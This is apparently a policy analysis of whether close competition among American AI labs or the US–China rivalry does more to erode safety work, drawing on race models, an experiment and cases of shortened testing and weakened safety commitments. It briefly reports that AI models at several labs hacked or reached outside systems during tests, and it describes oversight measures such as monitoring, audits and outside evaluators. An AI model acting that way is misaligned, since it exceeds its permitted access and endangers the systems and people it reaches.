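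One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as a common rule would achieve.

### What Gan's figures depend on

The 18 months and the 75% risk are assumptions that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and then made the contest just strong enough for them to choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that fast despite such a high risk, but not whether the real contest is that strong.

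If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the difference falls from 65% to 44%. If that risk is below about 12%, labs would use more than half their compute for capability research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff. Halving the strength of the contest and leaving everything else at its original value lowers the risk from 75% to 49%.

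The benefit of delay also depends on progress in safety research. If researchers learned nothing new about safety in the extra months, delay would only lengthen the time spent with dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

### When a month's lead matters

The labs in Gan's model start even, so the model doesn't measure closeness directly, but its formula for the prize also applies when one lab is ahead. In Gan's baseline, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 1.08. In the more decisive contest shown in the last column, each month multiplies them by 1.65.

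| Present lead | Chance of winning gained from one more month, Gan's baseline | The same, in a more decisive contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.9 points | 12.2 points |
| 2 months | 1.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 8 months | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |

In the baseline, closeness hardly affects the pressure to race, because a leader gains almost as much from another month when it is eight months ahead as when it is level. In the more decisive contest, a level lab gains 17 times as much from another month as one that is eight months ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the Emery-Xu model, also reports that enmity does more harm in a decisive race.

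A lead in the commercial race doesn't look very decisive so far, because customers can switch models and labs that lose first place keep competing. The expected prize is still huge. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* reports that SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes a potential market of $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. The essay argues that the first lab to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work as well as people, won't capture such a windfall.

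Income along the way also makes a race safer. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who earn something at every step and compete for a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything in a setback. When the risk of a setback is 60%, unsafe development takes over in short races, where the final prize matters most, and safe development takes over in long ones. In short races, developers as a group would be better off developing safely once the risk exceeds 33%, but under competition they do so only when it exceeds 78%.

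AI companies already earn money from each release, which makes their race more like the long one. Governments may care more about the final prize. The US–China race would be far more decisive than the commercial one if the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the other militarily. Ding's point about slow adoption makes such dominance less likely. A separate RAND model of the international race compares the perceived benefit of arriving first with the perceived risks, and suggests incentives will keep favoring acceleration.

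### More racers

Adding a lab makes the others race harder in Gan's model. With two labs, each spends 11% of its compute on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each spends 50% and the risk is 75%. With four, each spends 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same regardless of the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs don't always race harder, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

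The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also links more firms to less safety. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they no longer expect to benefit from achieving AGI, but they race even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, one of the economists, explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that quits would still suffer in a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

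In one model of the race to AGI, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it can also make AGI safer if there are few firms, because each then has enough to pursue both speed and safety. If that applies to countries, American chip controls could make AGI less safe, because a Chinese lab short of compute might cut safety research before capability research.

The economists also think rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment by one firm. But Gan finds that when labs are level and one slows slightly, the others slow only if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of a lab's value. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the rest of a lab's value, and with five, more than 15 times.

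Restraint might therefore work better in a race between two governments than in a race among five companies, if each government can control its own labs. If neither can, the US–China race has about ten competitors, and an agreement between the governments would leave out the people who decide how fast to develop AI.

### Who bears the damage

In Gan's model, each of the three labs counts only its own lost profits. If each counted the losses its research could cause all three, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%, even with the prize unchanged. Real companies probably count an even smaller share of the damage, because a catastrophe would also harm billions of people who own no part of any lab.

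A government should count more of the harm from a global catastrophe than a lab would, since its own citizens would be among the victims. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population and Chinese people about 17%, so most of the victims would be people neither government is responsible for.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan argues that a shared catastrophe may not deter either country. If it would hit both of them whoever caused it, fear of it no longer affects the choice between going first and letting the other go first. Tan uses this to explain why the United States and China are increasing their AI investment while acknowledging the danger. The argument works only if the rival would go ahead anyway and be just as dangerous. A country that could get its rival to stop by stopping itself would still have good reason to stop.

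A race is also more dangerous if the loser can cause a catastrophe. Emery and colleagues found that the danger grows as overall safety depends more on the eventual loser. The loser tends to be the side that was behind, which cuts more corners, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. This is especially concerning for open-weight models, which most Chinese labs publish, because a lab can't withdraw a model after others have downloaded it.

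### When slowing down pays

The labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it, so none of them can reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn to control more capable AI, but more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed. Neither firm is in danger while both stay at or below the threshold. If the more capable firm goes above it, both risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits.

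Suppose that a firm's own full-speed development raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's lowers them by 30%, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. To keep the example simple, let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold. There are two comparisons to make:

1. If both firms race instead of pacing (keeping to the threshold), they develop twice as fast. The extra growth in profits is worth 0.5 × (40% − 30%) = 5% a year to each firm.
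2. If the rival always races, its progress costs a firm the same whatever the firm does. A leader that races instead of pacing therefore gains 0.5 × 40% = 20% a year.

If the hazard is below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain pacing, because racing is worth the risk. Between 5% and 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning neither firm can gain by switching alone. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

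Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rises at three quarters of full speed, the limits fall from 5% and 20% to 2.5% and 10%.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. A leader at the threshold can slow down, let its rival catch up, and then pace alongside it. The larger its lead, the more profit it gives up by doing this. The table applies the model's formulas to the example, with future profits discounted at 15% a year. Leads are measured in months of full-speed progress.

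| Hazard above the threshold | Largest lead the leader will give up | Longest time a model can stay hidden if pacing is to last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5% a year | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 8% | 12 months | 24 months |

At a hazard of 6%, a leader two months ahead will slow down, but one eight months ahead will keep racing. This reverses the rule that smaller leads mean less safety. The exact figures depend on invented profits, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. When the hazard is in the range where a leader could either slow down or keep racing, it is more willing to let a close rival catch up than a distant one.

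A leader that is already above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but this kind of pacing ends with the two sides level. China might accept parity, since Salib expects it to reject permanent second place, but Amodei's plan is meant to prevent parity. American labs wouldn't necessarily object to parity with one another, since several have spent years taking turns in the lead.

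### Hidden progress and trust

Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their best models. Suppose both firms agree to pace, but neither can see the other's new models until they are released four months later. A firm that secretly goes back to full speed will be two months ahead before its rival notices. If the rival then races too, the cheater keeps that lead.

The last column of the table shows how long models can stay hidden before cheating becomes worthwhile. At a hazard of 5.5%, the limit is four months. American labs probably keep models unreleased for two to six months, so their delays could be long enough to make pacing fail. At higher hazards, the same delays would do no harm. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models would shorten the hidden period, which is a reason to give evaluators the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

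Between the United States and China, the problem of hidden progress may be mostly on the American side. Chinese labs seem to release models sooner, so China would have more reason to worry about hidden progress than the United States would. China would also have to trust an evaluator working inside American companies.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh studied trust between firms that can't restart once they stop. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

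Better monitoring doesn't always help. A firm that expects to know almost immediately when its rival stops may wait for the rival to go first. With moderate trust, faster detection can therefore make an early stop impossible, until detection becomes fast enough for the firms to rely on each other again.

American lab leaders have at least said publicly that they would slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. These statements are weak evidence of trust, because they don't commit anyone to anything, but there is less reason to expect trust between two governments that each suspect the other of seeking military dominance.

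### How the one behind behaves

In several models, laggards have more reason to take risks because they are likely to lose if they play safe. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The main analysis covers 338 online participants, each of whom played a company in a race against one other person.

In every round, both players chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

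| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was further ahead got 100 points, worth £2, or the players split the points if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was proportional to the player's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

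From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The scoring may explain why even a 90% maximum risk of a setback didn't deter people. If a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. With one unsafe choice, the player wins outright with a 10% risk of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average. Level rivals face the same pressure in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

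The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers hadn't planned to test it, and the result depends on the statistical model. In the most detailed model, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just played safe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. In a simpler model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, perhaps because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

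The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe moves. In the most detailed model, a player who had just moved safely had about 80% higher odds of moving unsafely next if the rival had just made an unsafe move. But even this effect shrank to about 30% and was no longer clearly significant in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

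The experiment doesn't show that competition itself causes unsafe development, since every player had a rival. Reckless players also put only themselves at risk, whereas a careless AI lab could harm its rivals. The result is modest evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking more risks themselves, and weaker evidence that those who are behind take more risks.

This would affect the two races differently. The American labs often change places, so any of them may feel pressure to catch up. The Chinese labs have been behind the American ones throughout, so they would feel that pressure most of the time. But if labs mainly copy their rivals, one reckless release could matter more than any lab's position in the race.

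### Is closeness the danger?

Closeness is most dangerous when a small lead decides who wins a large prize and neither side expects the other to slow down. If a month's lead hardly changes each side's chance of winning, a close race creates only slightly more pressure than one with a wide gap. If rivals can see each other's progress and expect restraint in return, closeness can even reduce the danger, because the leader gives up less by slowing down.

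A racer may also keep taking risks after its rival has fallen far behind. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of how the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

The gap in months alone is therefore a poor guide to a race's danger. American labs are closer to one another, but they are also better placed to monitor and trust each other. The US–China race is less close, and its danger depends heavily on whether the winner would gain lasting power over the other country, which nobody has good evidence about.

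In the table, E marks an entry that rests mainly on evidence and J one that rests mainly on judgment.

| Factor | Intra-US race | US–China race | Where it adds more danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness | Second lab usually one to three months behind (E) | About five months in public (E), about eight with unreleased models (J) | Intra-US, if a small lead decides the prize (J) |
| Prize for arriving first | Large, but losing first place hasn't knocked labs out (E) | Possibly lasting military power (J) | US–China (J) |
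| Number of racers | Three close labs and two further back (E) | Two, if governments control their labs (J) | Intra-US (J) |
| Share of the damage each counts | Mostly the company's own losses (J) | Also harm to the country's own citizens (J) | Intra-US (J) |
| Knowledge of rivals | Shared suppliers, staff who change jobs (E) | Less known about unreleased models (J) | US–China (J) |
| Trust that others would stop | Public support for a joint slowdown (E) | Probably low (J) | US–China (J) |
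| Behavior of the one behind | Position changes often (E) | China consistently behind (E), so perhaps readier to take risks (J) | US–China, slightly (J) |

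## Which race has driven cuts in safety work

Race models alone can't settle which race does more harm, but past decisions about safety testing also provide evidence. Companies have shortened safety tests, governments have refused to require them, and both have usually given reasons. Those reasons show which rival they had in mind, and the dates of the decisions can be checked to see whether that rival had just caught up.

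### American companies racing one another

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other and using China as an excuse. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and its leaders haven't made it a national goal, even though American technologists and officials talk of a race with China to reach it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

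Kyle Chan (2026) told Congress much the same. Beijing mainly wants AI to improve industry and public services, and Chinese companies are competing on other goals, such as making models cheaper and building them into robots and cars. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI at all, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions it only cautiously. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require.

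American companies have used competition with China to argue for what they want from Washington. The publication Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

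The measured gaps fit this view. The second-place American lab is usually one to three months behind the first and competes for the same customers. If the leader added three months of testing, it could lose first place to a domestic rival long before a Chinese lab caught up.

But readers can infer little about Chinese labs from evidence about Beijing's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and their models put pressure on American companies whatever the government intends. The Transformer article also draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for the argument in The Wire China. And even if American officials are wrong about China's aims, their fear can weaken safety rules as much as if they were right.

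### Governments with nobody above them

The opposite view is that the US–China race is worse despite the longer lag, because governments have more to fear from losing and nobody can make them stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) provides most of the arguments for this view but doesn't rank the two races. It warns that if the two countries race to build AI far more capable than people, the other side might win, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. Racing would make a loss of control more likely by leaving less time for safety research and encouraging secrecy. It would also make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

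Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red". Officials who find losing the race unacceptable might tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI. By the ratio of lead to enmity, a Chinese rival eight months behind matters more than an American one two months behind if its enmity is over four times as high. That is plausible if governments fear foreign domination while companies fear only lost sales.

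The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but that a government might launch an unsafe AI to keep its rival from launching one first.

The other difference is enforcement. Within a country, regulators can sometimes stop companies from lowering their standards to compete. Rendall and colleagues point out that this is much harder between sovereign states, where the least cautious state may decide the outcome for everyone.

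A longer lead doesn't remove the danger of war and might increase it. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were nearing AGI. China could see a large American lead as a reason to act before it became permanent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

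Much of this argument is about a race between the United States and China that may not have started. Rendall and colleagues say that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### How one race could feed the other

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physical resources. Some critics think separating the two is a mistake. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and national-security goals a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government support.

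In that case, competition between companies creates the pressure to cut safety work, and fear of China keeps governments from passing rules that would limit the cuts. If this view is right, the record should show that companies that cut safety work were mostly worried about American rivals, while governments that refused to require it mostly cited China.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The two best-known reports of shortened testing are about OpenAI. The company's safety team had to fit its tests of GPT-4o into about a week before the model's launch in May 2024, according to The Washington Post. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

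In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and it named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may explain some of the difference, but a GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

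A more recent report is harder to link to either race. On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the story appeared while Altman was on stage presenting products meant to make AI more independent. Basu's summary doesn't mention a rival, and the executives may have ignored the warnings because they were in a hurry or because they didn't believe them.

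### Promises that depend on rivals

Three of the leading developers account for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

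The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that whether the company adopted the measures might depend on whether the rest of the field did. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without proper ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

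Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to promise this alone while competitors pressed ahead. According to Time, the company would now delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. If every company adopted the same condition, at most one would have to delay at any time, and none would if each believed that another was ahead.

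This is stronger evidence than the reports about testing, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for weakening a promise. It doesn't show that Anthropic then did less safety work. None of these policies limits the exception to American rivals or Chinese ones, so either race could trigger it. An American company will probably reach a dangerous capability first, but a Chinese lab may be the first to release it without comparable safeguards, because users can remove the protections from an open-weight model.

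In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Its executives cited a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead, which points more clearly to rivalry between countries. But the pledge limited what customers could use AI for, and dropping it didn't shorten any safety test.

### Rules refused in China's name

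In government, opponents of safety rules have cited China far more openly. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his stated objections were that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

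President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model and a week before R1 alarmed investors. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the revocation afterward, saying that R1 proved Trump right because Biden had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

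The same argument appeared in 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. A lobbyist quoted in Lawfare said that separate state rules would slow the country in its race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a similar claim from a congressional hearing, that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not burden developers with European-style rules. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. That December, Trump issued an order to identify state AI laws that the administration might challenge, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to fight them in court, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

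The clearest numerical change came in June 2026, when Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had postponed signing a similar policy because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological edge, the Associated Press reported in Newsday.

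Even a 90-day delay would have left the United States ahead of China, since its lead was then more than six months on the ECI. The 90 days might not have delayed releases at all, because leading labs probably hold their models for two to six months before release anyway. But participation is voluntary, so a lab that waited 90 days could have lost its place to an American rival that didn't take part.

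### Had the rival just caught up?

If a close race causes cuts in safety work, the cuts should come soon after a rival gains ground. The table compares the main cases with the ECI record and the dates of major releases.

| Date | What happened | Rival cited | The gap at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week | Google | OpenAI had retaken first place from Anthropic five weeks earlier |
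| September 2024 | California's governor vetoed SB 1047 | China, by the bill's opponents | OpenAI's o1 had just raised the frontier by 6.6 points |
| January 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's order | China, afterward | DeepSeek released R1 the same day |
| February 2025 | Google dropped its weapons pledge | No country named | R1 had come out two weeks earlier |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gave some o3 testers less than a week | Google, Meta and xAI | Google had taken first place on March 31 |
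| December 2025 | Trump ordered action against state laws | Unnamed adversaries | The Chinese lag was over seven months |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to stop | Competitors in general | Anthropic was about a point behind OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Trump asked for 30 days of early access | No country named | The Chinese lag had grown from five months to over six since April |

OpenAI shortened both sets of tests within five weeks after the lead changed among American labs. Anthropic's policy change came almost 11 weeks after such a change. This pattern could easily be a coincidence, because the lead changed so often that about 22% of the days between March 2023 and September 2026 fell within five weeks after a change. If the three decisions had happened on random days, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that at least two fell in such a period. The five-week limit is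 also based on these same cases, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

The government decisions haven't varied with the size of the American lead over China. Politicians and lobbyists used the China argument when the lead was growing, when it was shrinking and when it was more than seven months. So a longer lead might not make Washington much more willing to regulate.

### What China has done

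China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society. The government reviews models before their public release, and companies need its approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even though the United States now allows the sales. This regulation suggests that the race with the United States isn't pushing Beijing to abandon safety. Graylin uses it to reject the claim that American companies can't accept rules because China won't slow down.

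These measures show that Beijing will hold its labs back, but not always for safety. The rules also enforce political censorship, and limits on buying American chips help Chinese chipmakers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list steps that address risk more directly, including work on a national AI law, a proposed oversight system and a safety association launched in February 2025. Those steps show an interest in safety, but they don't limit how capable Chinese labs may make their models.

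American talk of a race may also weaken the case for safety inside China. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is only one person's account, but the race could reduce safety work in this way even if Beijing isn't trying to reach AGI first.

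Moonshot is the best counterexample to the idea that a lab will give up safety to catch the leader. While it was catching up with the leading labs, it left out the cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro and accepted a lower hacking score. But the precaution had limited effect, and the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks.

If Chinese labs cut corners on safety to rush a release, they too may be worried about domestic competitors such as Alibaba or ByteDance rather than OpenAI. Graylin describes Chinese labs as fierce commercial rivals competing to survive.

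### Labs that held back

American companies have also delayed models to their own disadvantage. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests, noting that the company couldn't take the weights back after publishing them. Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, the same day, but OpenAI still waited until August to release its own.

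Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. The company may have been two to four months ahead then, which fits the theory that a larger lead makes restraint easier. But OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later, and Graylin notes that it matched Mythos Preview in hacking tests. An American rival therefore undid much of the effect of Anthropic's restraint in about two weeks, while the nearest Chinese rival, Zhipu, took about five months to do so with GLM-5.3.

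Both companies now reportedly have stronger models that they haven't released. Altman has also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. This suggests OpenAI wants to limit pressure from investors, but it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Close competition doesn't always prevent delays, then, but we can't tell from these cases how much longer the companies would have waited without it.

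### The White House accord

The most prominent attempt to restrain the commercial race is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems.
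2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signing came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only a start.

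Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, audits could lower the risk by making labs do more safety work, but labs would respond by racing harder. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but the example shows why promising to check models more carefully doesn't stop companies from racing.

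Karpf raised a different problem shortly before the signing, in response to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. Banks let supervisors work in their offices because the government requires it. Karpf expects evaluators without government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. They might also hope for a far better-paid job at the company they are checking.

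Secrecy is another weakness. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. The government has also kept its framework for reviewing models under the June order confidential, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump that September to release it.

### Antitrust law

A voluntary agreement between labs to slow down might be illegal. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

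The accord, which the companies signed 11 days after the lawsuit, commits them to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the benefits of joint research and standards against any harm to competition, so talks about audits probably carry less legal risk than talks about how quickly to release better models. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

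A law that applied to every American developer would largely avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, shows that a government can impose duties on all large developers at once, despite the warnings about China. It requires them to publish safety frameworks but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

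No court or legislature can do the same for the United States and China, so any limit on both countries needs their consent. They have agreed on at least one. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement covers one use of AI and doesn't restrict which models either country can train.

Cooperation between the United States and China on broader AI safety has looked less promising. In May 2026, Transformer cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. But Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms-control agreement. In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits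 reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving further apart on AI governance.

Checking compliance with an agreement would also be difficult. Capable models are easier to copy and harder to measure than missiles, and better algorithms may eventually let developers build dangerous AI on widely available hardware. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if the two governments can't agree on limits. It would give whichever country builds dangerous AI first a better chance of knowing how to control it.
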